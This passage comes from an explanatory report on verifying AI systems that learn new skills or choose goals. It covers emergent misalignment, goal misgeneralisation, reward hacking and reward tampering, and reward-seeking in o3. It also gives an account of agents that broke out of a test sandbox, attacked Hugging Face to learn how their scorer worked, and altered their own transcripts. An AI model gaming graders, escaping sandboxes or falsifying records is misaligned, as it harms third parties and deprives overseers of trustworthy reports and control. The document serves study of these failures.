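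*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes the process in a more recent agent. The agent first writes a document that defines what the skill is for and how to call it. It then plans the files the skill needs and generates the scripts and tests. If a test fails, the agent revises or regenerates the skill. If the skill passes, the agent stores it with a record of its inputs and past use, so that the agent can find the skill again for a similar task.

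The agent writes both the skill and the tests, so the tests can miss its mistakes. If an office agent saves a refund program that wrongly treats every price as including tax, the agent's tests will probably contain the same mistake, and the program will pass. Voyager had an independent check because Minecraft determined whether the agent had made a pickaxe.

Results from 2026 suggest that this check matters a great deal. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, cites the SkillsBench benchmark, on which agents using skills they had written themselves scored on average 1.3 percentage points lower than agents with no skills. Only one of five configurations improved. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites further studies with similar findings. In one, skills that models wrote for data science worked no better than the task instructions alone. In another, random rule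 files helped coding agents about as much as carefully chosen ones, so it is unclear how much the content of a skill file contributes. According to *SkillCoach* (2026), the benefits also become less reliable when agents have to search large libraries or reuse skills over time.

These experiments measured task success rather than safety, and a skill that doesn't help may still do harm. *SoK* warns of "skill debt", a buildup of unverified skills similar to the shortcuts that accumulate in old software. Still, stored programs have one clear advantage over trained parameters. Each function is a file, so an engineer can see when one is added, read it and delete it.

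*Skill-V* (2026) proposes storing each skill with the conditions under which it applies and the observable behaviour to expect from it. In the notation used for the delivery robot, the procedure is *f*, the conditions are *X* and the expected behaviour is a simple *S*. The agent can then check each new use against the expected behaviour and correct the conditions if they prove wrong. This would catch a refund program that fails on foreign currencies, provided the expected result was right. But an agent that writes its own specification can only verify itself against its own understanding of the job. People still have to validate that understanding, for instance by deciding whether the agent should issue refunds at all.

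### Abilities that come with general training

General-purpose models acquire functions without developers adding them one by one. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It has to translate to predict what follows "The French for bread is", and being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum. Developers don't need to add a term to the loss or write a separate training programme for either skill.

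When an agent stores its skills as files, a new file shows when it gained a function, but a general-purpose model has no such record. Its developers may discover an ability months after release, when a user first asks for it, even though the parameters have not changed since testing. The model can therefore have functions its developers do not know about, and the safety case covers only the known ones.

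### Testing without a requirement

Suppose an engineer notices that the delivery robot has begun to open doors. Nobody can verify the new behaviour until someone writes requirements for it. Deciding what those requirements should be is a matter of validation, and may involve asking residents, insurers or the fire brigade rather than checking the robot's logs. The engineer also has to repeat the hazard analysis, because nobody has considered what could happen when the robot opens a door, such as a cat escaping.

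Requirements that apply to the whole robot provide some protection in the meantime. A rule that no part of the robot may press on anything with more than 30 newtons applies to doors as well as parcels, even if its author never thought of doors. But such rules have to be crude, because the same 30 newtons that is gentle for a front door is far too much for a child's face.

The new function can also interfere with the old ones. Ten functions form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds 10 more. If larger groups can interact too, the number of non-empty combinations rises from 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 to 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047. The 1,024 additions are the new function alone and with each earlier combination. If each pair or combination needs about 300 tests without a failure, as the freeway closures did, the new pairs need about 3,000 tests and all the new combinations need about 307,200.

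Engineers can usually rule out most of these combinations. For example, the robot never hands over a parcel while it is charging. And if its bell and its battery gauge share no hardware, software or data, nobody needs to test them together. This argument fails for functions that share the parameters of one neural network, because training on any of them may change all the others. The network can forget old skills, or keep them but start to use them differently.

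### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an example of such interference. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a narrow set of examples that taught it to write code with security holes. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

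The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a misalignment rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even 6 per cent is alarming for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences that did not steer the model towards harm. For one that began with a friend's betrayal, a model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the friend with a gun and then shooting. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect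 generally grew with model size.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among eight open models trained on 13 datasets. The two results need not conflict, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, which left out the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found the strongest effects. Domingues and colleagues also used more kinds of training data, including bad advice, and asked about eight specific kinds of misbehaviour. The most affected model by their measure had only 14 billion parameters, but it had also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its score.

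The kind of training data strongly affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models they tried. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to about 21 to 24 per cent.

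One explanation is that the model learned how villains and manipulators talk from its original training text, and the narrow training strengthens that pattern as well as teaching the narrow task. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features in four open models that fit this account. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They traced such features back to web documents and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably reproduce the effect, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did, so the format of the training data seems to matter as well as its subject.

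*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that the effect is fragile. In its experiments, a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this quick recovery turned out to depend on differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This weakens claims about how permanent the effect is, but developers still have reason to worry, because they would be unlikely to expect the length of an answer to affect a model's safety.

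Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping the training early. In five of the seven code-training runs where misalignment appeared, they could stop before it emerged and keep at least 90 per cent of the new skill, but they could not do this in any of the medical-advice runs. The method also relies on a test that detects the misalignment in time. Under hostile prompting, one model stopped early did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code, but another behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

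These experiments show that engineers can't assume it is enough to test only the function they have changed. For the safety case, this matters more than whether every model is vulnerable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards, which may help engineers choose further tests.

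### Searching for abilities nobody specified

Developers can look for unknown functions in several ways. They can start from possible harms and build a task for each, for example by leaving the delivery robot beside a locked gate with a parcel for the house behind it. They can pay people, or use another model, to invent tasks they have not thought of. After an update, they can run the old and new versions on a wide range of inputs and study any differences. If any of these searches finds the robot opening a locked gate, the developers know it has that function, and someone can start writing requirements for it.

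Finding no misbehaviour is much weaker evidence, partly because of sampling. If eight randomly chosen questions reveal none, the true rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With 240 questions the limit falls to about 1.2 per cent, but it applies only to questions of the same kind. Domingues and colleagues found that eight models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on Betley's eight questions. On the researchers' own, more specific test, discrimination had risen by 18 per cent of the maximum possible increase.

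A test may also fail to bring out an ability that the system has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises evidence that three common remedies for emergent misalignment work partly by making it conditional, so that the model behaves well until a particular context appears in the prompt. Some of these contexts look harmless. A model may also appear robust because of the training method used. One of the eight models in Domingues and colleagues' study hardly changed, but their training technique left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

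The value of a negative result depends on how likely the test was to detect the ability if the robot had it. Suppose the developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot can open locked gates. If their test would detect this ability only 30 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 15 per cent. If the test would detect it 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

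Developers can estimate that detection rate by training copies of the robot to open gates and measuring how often testers who haven't been told discover the ability. But a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and developers can plant only abilities they have already imagined. They should also repeat the search when the robot gets a new arm, a new skill library or access to another system, since any of these may turn a harmless partial skill into a working function.

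## Systems designed to choose their own goals

A robot that can open locked gates might do so to deliver parcels or to reach a power socket, depending on its goals. People usually supply those goals, but some researchers design systems that choose their own, mainly for places where nobody is available to give instructions. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, gives the example of unmanned underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact with their operators for weeks.

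### What "choosing a goal" can mean

A system chooses a new outcome when its ranking of outcomes, *U*, changes without a person making or ordering the change. People also describe three weaker abilities as "choosing its own goals". The delivery robot could have any of these four abilities.

The robot *chooses a means* when a dispatcher sends it to 14 Mill Lane and it takes the canal path instead of the main road. The dispatcher set the goal, and *U* stays the same.

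The system *chooses from a list* when the shop asks it to deliver a meal, deliver a parcel and recharge its battery, and it decides which to do first. If it follows a fixed rule, such as hot food first unless the battery is below 15 per cent, *U* again stays the same. If it can learn a different rule, *U* may change even though people wrote every goal on the list.

A delivery robot *forms a subgoal* when it goes back to look for a parcel that fell out at a kerb. Nobody told it to search, but it does so only because it has to find the parcel to deliver it. Its utility function, *U*, already ranked a delivered parcel above a lost one.

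It *changes what counts as success* when it starts to put a full battery before its deliveries. This always changes *U*.

A subgoal can look like a change in *U*, because both produce behaviour that nobody asked for. A tester can tell them apart by removing the reason for the subgoal. If the shop tells the robot during its search that the customer already has a replacement and the lost parcel no longer matters, a robot that was searching only to deliver the parcel will stop. If it keeps searching, it may now pursue lost parcels for their own sake, or it may have misread the message. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) describes a principle from Castelfranchi and colleagues that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal serves others it already has, which would rule out pursuing lost parcels for their own sake.

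*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. It defines a system as having "functional agency" if it can act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grip after dropping things can do all this without changing its objective, so functional agency requires only autonomy in means, as does forming a subgoal. A system begins to have autonomy in ends when it can change what counts as success, or the rule it uses to rank a list of goals.

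Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction between weak and strong autonomy. In this proposal for future machines, a strongly autonomous system would have a "self-modification function" that could rebuild the part of itself that evaluates its actions, including its goals. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), current AI systems remain mostly reactive, driven by prompts, preset objectives or reward functions.

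Fisher, Collins and colleagues, mainly from the University of Liverpool, instead distinguish adaptive from autonomous systems in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. In their account, feedback from the environment drives an adaptive system, while an autonomous one also relies on its own beliefs and motivations. If both repeatedly meet the same situation, the adaptive system makes the same decision every time, perhaps recognising the situation faster, but the autonomous one may eventually decide differently.

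Suppose the delivery robot finds the same lift out of order five mornings in a row. According to Fisher and colleagues, an adaptive robot would wait for it again on the sixth morning, while an autonomous one might take the ramp. But the robot on the ramp would still be delivering the parcel, so a new decision doesn't prove that it has a new goal. Fisher and colleagues call the example simplistic, and it also understates what adaptive systems can do. The adaptive flight controllers described earlier responded differently to the same command after changing their gains.

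### Goal-driven autonomy

If designers could list the right goal for every situation, a robot would only have to look it up. Aha's interest is in settings too varied for such a list. One method for these settings is goal-driven autonomy, in which the system treats a failed prediction as a reason to reconsider its goals. An operator supplies the first goal, say delivering a parcel to 14 Mill Lane. A planning program then works out a series of actions and predicts the state of the world after each one. After crossing the road, for example, the robot should be on the far pavement with 1.2 kilograms in its load compartment. As it carries out the plan, it repeats four steps:

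1. *Detect a discrepancy.* The robot compares its observations with the prediction. The compartment scale reads zero.
2. *Explain it.* The log shows a jolt at the kerb just as the weight disappeared, so the robot infers that the parcel fell out there.
3. *Form a goal.* A rule links lost loads to the goal of getting the parcel back into the compartment.
4. *Rank the goals.* The robot compares the new goal with those already waiting. If a lost parcel has priority 8 and a hot meal priority 6, it goes back to the kerb while the soup cools.

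The planner then makes a new plan with new predictions, and the cycle starts again.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha presented an early agent of this kind, ARTUE, in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. In one scenario, ARTUE controlled a ship carrying cargo. When a storm blew up, it added the goals of seeking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking vessel. But experts had written the rules that produced these goals and had set the goals' priorities. By the definition of learning used for the thermostat and the engine controller, ARTUE's response was not learning, because its rules for choosing goals never changed.

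The newest systems still depend on such rules. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) simulates a boat that picks up tsunami survivors around nine islands and carries them to a base, two at a time. Waves can wash passengers overboard. If the boat arrives with fewer people than expected, a rule gives it the goal of returning to the last area it searched. The researchers measured the value of this goal by running batches of 100 simulations with and without the rule.

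With unlimited time, the boat with the rule saved many more people whenever waves covered at least 10 per cent of the grid, but its missions took longer. When missions were limited to 1,000 time steps, the two versions saved almost the same share of people, and the rule gave a small, statistically significant advantage only when waves covered 30 or 40 per cent of the grid. Whether the extra goal is worth pursuing therefore depends on the time available, but the boat doesn't take this into account. It puts each new goal at the top of its stack, always pursues the top goal first, and then returns to the older ones. Its designers fixed that order, the initial goals, the rules for forming new ones, and the conditions for counting a goal as achieved or impossible.

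A system can also learn some of these rules. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, built T-ARTUE, a version of ARTUE that learned from a simulated expert which goal to select in each situation and how important it was. T-ARTUE reached 90 per cent of the best achievable performance after five practice missions in a submarine hunt and 15 in the storm scenario. But when the expert answered its questions and never criticised its choices, an early wrong assumption could persist and cause what Powell and colleagues call catastrophic failure. Because T-ARTUE learned how to rank its goals, mistakes in its training could change *U*, even though the available types of goal stayed the same.

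Some researchers doubt that a system needs separate machinery to choose its goals. In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) gave a simulated Navy ship one fixed aim, to minimise a total penalty. Each move added 1 to the penalty, losing the Navy ship added 40 and losing a cargo ship added 80. Before each move, the ship's planner generated 30 possible arrangements of hidden submarines, planned five steps ahead in each, and chose the move with the lowest average penalty. The ship began to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal, and it outperformed ships that followed fixed patrol routes.

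McKenney and Ruml's experiment shows that a ship can appear to switch goals, from staying put to defending a convoy, while *U* stays the same. An observer who sees only the switch therefore can't conclude that the system has autonomy in ends. The experiment can't show which design is better, because McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE on the same task.

### Agents that set their own practice goals

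Other systems choose goals in order to learn. A robot with a free afternoon could practise thousands of things, but it would waste time on tasks that it has already mastered or can't yet do at all. One solution is to practise wherever its success rate is changing fastest. *Learning progress* on a goal *g* is the improvement that further practice would bring:

learning progress(*g*) = success rate on *g* after more practice − success rate on *g* now

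Nobody can measure the future success rate, so Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use recent change as a guide:

absolute learning progress(*g*) = |estimated success rate now − estimated success rate earlier|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts, so the robot also practises skills that are getting worse. Suppose the delivery robot's success rate has risen from 20 to 50 per cent at pressing lift buttons and from 96 to 98 per cent at handing over parcels, has fallen from 90 to 82 per cent at braking on gravel, and remains at zero at climbing stairs. The scores, in that order, are 0.30, 0.02, 0.08 and 0. If it chose in proportion to these scores, the robot would spend 75 per cent of its attempts on lift buttons, 5 per cent on parcels, 20 per cent on gravel and none on stairs.

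That would be a mistake if the robot were about to learn to climb stairs, so MAGELLAN also makes some choices at random. By the end of training, a fifth of all choices are random. The shares then become 65 per cent for lift buttons, 21 for gravel, 9 for parcels and 5 for stairs.

Estimating success rates is hard when there are many goals. Gaven and colleagues tested their agent, a small language model, in a text game where it could pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. The agent had 25,000 goals, 80 per cent of which were impossible, such as growing a plant without water. In 500,000 attempts, an agent that chose at random would try each goal only about 20 times and waste some 400,000 attempts on impossible ones. Their method, MAGELLAN, uses the language model's representations of meaning to estimate success on similar goals together, so practice with one plant also updates the estimate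 for another.

Across eight repetitions, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to reach a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category. A method that used such groups learned faster. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small models and controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world.

MAGELLAN chooses goals from a list fixed by its designers. They also fixed the test for success and the formula that makes one goal more attractive than another, so the agent has autonomy only in means. In a real street, practice has consequences that the formula leaves out. If the delivery robot is improving equally fast at opening the shop's test door and a neighbour's car door, the formula gives both goals the same score. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, warn that a curious robot might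 search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a way to direct practice towards objects relevant to what users want. This would keep the delivery robot away from most handbags, but it could still break a customer's front door, because front doors are relevant to deliveries.

A designer could let a language model choose the goals instead of using a formula. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with people who were free to choose what to learn. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model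 behaved much alike. Newer models may do better, and Molinaro and colleagues note that the result still needs confirmation in practical settings. For now, a model's choice is weak evidence of what its users would have chosen, and systems that all run the same model might all make the same poor choice.

### The argument that verification presupposes fixed aims

Autonomy in ends seems to threaten verification itself. The argument has three premises:

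1. Verification needs a specification.
2. A specification presupposes what people want from the system.
3. A system that changes what it seeks can meet every old requirement and still be unwanted.

If all three are true, verifying such a system against its old specification can't show that it is still acceptable. The two main replies are that engineers can verify that the system obeys prohibitions whatever its goal is, and that a fixed higher goal restores a standard to verify against.

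Both replies are attempts to supply a specification that still applies after the system's goals change. They leave unchallenged the first premise, which is true by definition.

### Prohibitions that hold for every goal

The prohibition reply challenges the second premise. An aviation authority can ban drones from the airspace around an airport without knowing where they are going. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes a car's transient goals, such as a destination, from invariant goals, such as safety, which the car must maintain throughout the journey.

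A simple proof shows that a filter on a robot's actions can keep it in permitted states whatever its goal. Suppose that the robot starts in a permitted state, that every permitted state offers at least one action leading to another permitted state, and that the robot correctly predicts where each action leads. If the filter blocks every action that does not lead to a permitted state, the robot is still in a permitted state after one step and, by the same reasoning, after any number of steps. The proof does not depend on the robot's goal, so it holds under any change in *U* that leaves the filter intact. Keeping the filter intact during operation is a separate engineering problem.

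In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested a similar idea on simulated drones with a standing order to avoid hazard zones. Before each move, a drone checks whether it is in a zone or would enter one. If so, one version stops and waits for a new command, while another looks for a detour. Neither version broke the order in the tests, whichever destinations a simulated user assigned.

But the simulation made the proof's conditions easy to satisfy. The zones had gaps between them, so a drone could never be trapped, and no zone ever moved onto a drone. The delivery robot has no such guarantee. If its rules forbid it from entering the road or stopping on the pavement, a fallen tree may leave it with no permitted action.

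The reply works against a strong version of the second premise, that a specification must presuppose the system's own goal, but not against a weaker version, because someone still has to decide what to prohibit. Fisher and colleagues note that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that people can identify in advance and will not change during the system's life. A list of prohibitions depends on much the same assumptions, so it could easily omit the socket in the stranger's hallway.

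Prohibitions also do not refute the third premise, because a robot that spends all day beside its charger might not break any of them. A requirement to deliver parcels would rule out that behavior, but it assumes we already know what people want the robot to do.

### A fixed higher goal

The other reply challenges the third premise. If the robot may form new goals only when they serve a fixed higher one, such as delivering today's parcels, its ultimate goal never changes. Engineers can then judge each new goal by whether it helps with the deliveries. This reply answers the argument in the cases of ARTUE, the rescue boat, the Navy ship and MAGELLAN, because their designers fixed the standard by which these systems choose goals.

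The standard must still be precise enough to check. "Deliver today's parcels" is precise but leaves the robot little to decide. "Be useful to the neighbourhood" gives the robot many more choices, but two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether clearing snow at five in the morning meets that standard.

A precise standard may also omit something important. Suppose the delivery robot minimises a total penalty, as the Navy ship did, with 20 points for a lost parcel and 1 for each minute of delay. It infers that someone has carried a parcel into a block of flats, where a six-minute search would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Searching has an expected penalty of 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16, which is less than 20, so the robot goes in. If its designers had added a 30-point penalty for entering a private building, the expected penalty for searching would be 46 and the robot would give the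 parcel up. Engineers can use the higher goal to check whether the robot is pursuing the aim they wrote down, but they still have to validate that aim.

The robot may also have a different goal from the one people think they have given it. Baldassarre and colleagues use "purpose" for what people want and "desire" for the robot's internal version of it, and treat aligning the two as an open problem. Designers can build in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged, but the robot has to learn others from its users, such as sorting fruit into separate containers. If all the pears in the examples are green and all the apples are red, it may learn to sort by colour and put green apples with the pears. Training can produce much more serious mismatches, as in systems that learn to tamper with their own rewards.

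A strongly autonomous system, as Yamada defines it, could also revise its highest goal. It would need a basis for preferring the new goal to the old one. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) finds a similar difficulty in theories of how people and animals select goals by their value, because these theories are circular and do not explain why an agent has one measure of value rather than another. If the system always uses the same measure to revise its goals, that measure is in effect its highest goal, and engineers can use it as the standard. If the measure can also change, nothing inside the system provides a fixed standard, and the third premise applies in full.

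People would then have to validate each new highest goal before the robot acts on it. They could require the robot to ask for approval, as T-ARTUE asked its expert which goal to select, but T-ARTUE asked less often when a situation closely resembled one it had stored. A robot built the same way would be least likely to ask when it had wrongly matched a new situation to an old one, so someone would also have to review the choices it made without asking.

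## When training leads a system to pursue outcomes nobody intended

A system can pursue the wrong outcome even if its designers never meant it to choose its own goals. When they train it on a reward, it may learn to bring about a different outcome that happened to earn the same reward. Its ranking of outcomes, *U*, then already differs from the one they intended when it is released.

### Three ways to miss the intended outcome

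*Reward hacking* means earning the reward without achieving its purpose. Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 point whenever the scale in its load compartment drops to zero at the customer's address. It can earn the point by tipping the parcel over the garden wall.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right in training, but the system learns a different goal that fits it equally well. Suppose people watch every practice delivery and award the point only when the customer is holding the parcel. If every customer in training waits under a lit porch lamp, the robot may learn to take parcels to lamps instead of customers. It would still earn every point in training, but on a street with lamp posts it could take parcels to those.

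*Reward tampering* means altering the source of the reward. A robot that could write to the computer storing its points could give itself a million points without leaving the depot.

Designers can detect only some of these failures from the score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the training reward once conditions change, while one that exploits a badly written reward scores highly. If the designers kept awarding points once the system was in use, low scores would alert them to the parcels under lamp posts but not to the ones in flower beds.

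The remedies differ too. Designers can correct a flawed reward, vary the training conditions to prevent misgeneralisation, and block the system's access to whatever computes its score. But the terms overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) counts direct manipulation of the grading system as a form of reward hacking.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game whose levels a program generates. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

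The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, using its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin. If it had instead earned 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, every run on every training level would have received the same score. The training program calculates its corrections from these scores, so it would have made the same corrections with either reward. Even a million more levels of the same kind would have added no information about which goal the agent was learning.

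When the training reward does not distinguish between two goals, the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour substitute goals that rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. This training did not indicate whether colour or shape mattered. When they then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

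In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. The delivery robot's designers would think of switching off some porch lamps only if they already suspected that the lamps were affecting what the robot learned.

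The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. An engineer who looked inside the system for its goal and relied on the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

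Success rates can also mislead, because an agent may reach the intended goal without pursuing it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from sometimes pursuing the coin.

### Reward hacking in language models

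Programming gives language models many chances to hack a reward. Developers often reward a model when its code passes automatic tests, and the model can pass by writing the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. For example, a function that should sort any list might just contain three prewritten lists and return the one that matches each test.

Researchers disagree about how to count such cases. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts confirmed cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If 100 of a model's 1,000 solutions pass and 41 of those cheat, the rate is 41 per cent by this measure but 4.1 per cent as a share of all solutions. *Countdown-Code* uses the smaller denominator because failing every test is not evidence that a model is honest.

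By that measure, the highest cheating rate on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, was 41 per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder. Rates rose in every model after further training, even though the researchers had not trained the models on HumanEval, which shows that cheating can spread to new tasks. The results are weak evidence about how often commercial products cheat, because these were small open models and the researchers had built the training environment to study cheating.

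Reward hacking rates from different experiments are hard to combine. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues against pooling cases in which a model exploits visible tests with those in which it manipulates the computer that runs the tests. It also recommends that researchers report whether the model could inspect the scoring code, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what counted as a hack, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole. Task wording also matters. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the instructions do not mention evaluation or oversight, so an agent has to come across any loophole while exploring its files and tools.

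### Models that follow the grader

A model that cheats on tests may have learned only a narrow trick, such as skipping the difficult ones. More worryingly, it may work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

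The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then put both copies in a situation where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

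They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke more promises when it believed that the grader rewards completion. That belief should not have had this effect if the system had cared about honesty for its own sake or about its developers' wishes.

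The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes models trained to please one party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified that party each time. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points on a question of coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model that was weaker at reward hacking.

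These results have limits. The o3 versions came from a run that developed capabilities without any safety training, so they do not represent a released product. The upward trend varied between tasks. The invented documents also had effects of their own. In the early version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The method does not show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

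### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, each investigated. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

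The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, so some may be impossible.

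OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and shared more than 70,000 messages and files. Some reached the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack, which compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved.

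METR inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. It classified 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing each to have several motives:

- 97 were interested in the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details more generally.
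- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

The main motive was understanding the scorer in about 60 per cent of cases and finding solutions or records in about 30 per cent, though METR says the two motives were often hard to distinguish. OpenAI instead emphasises agents looking for solutions online.

Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked a company largely to learn how to get past this check. According to METR, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Like the late version of o3, they acted on what they believed about the grader.

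Some agents also tried to tamper with the grading process or falsify the record of their own actions. METR did not see any agent find a general way to fool the scorer, but it found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The alterations were all apparently small tests. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see.

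OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

METR's conclusions about motive are less certain than its counts might suggest. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read the transcripts, and had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model may act on a belief it never writes down. METR's remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

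According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### A new goal or a badly specified task

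People disagree about whether such agents have acquired a goal of their own or are following a badly written task too literally. The answer affects the remedy, because a better specification should help with a system that follows its instructions exactly, but a system that has learned to put its score first may disregard the new specification too.

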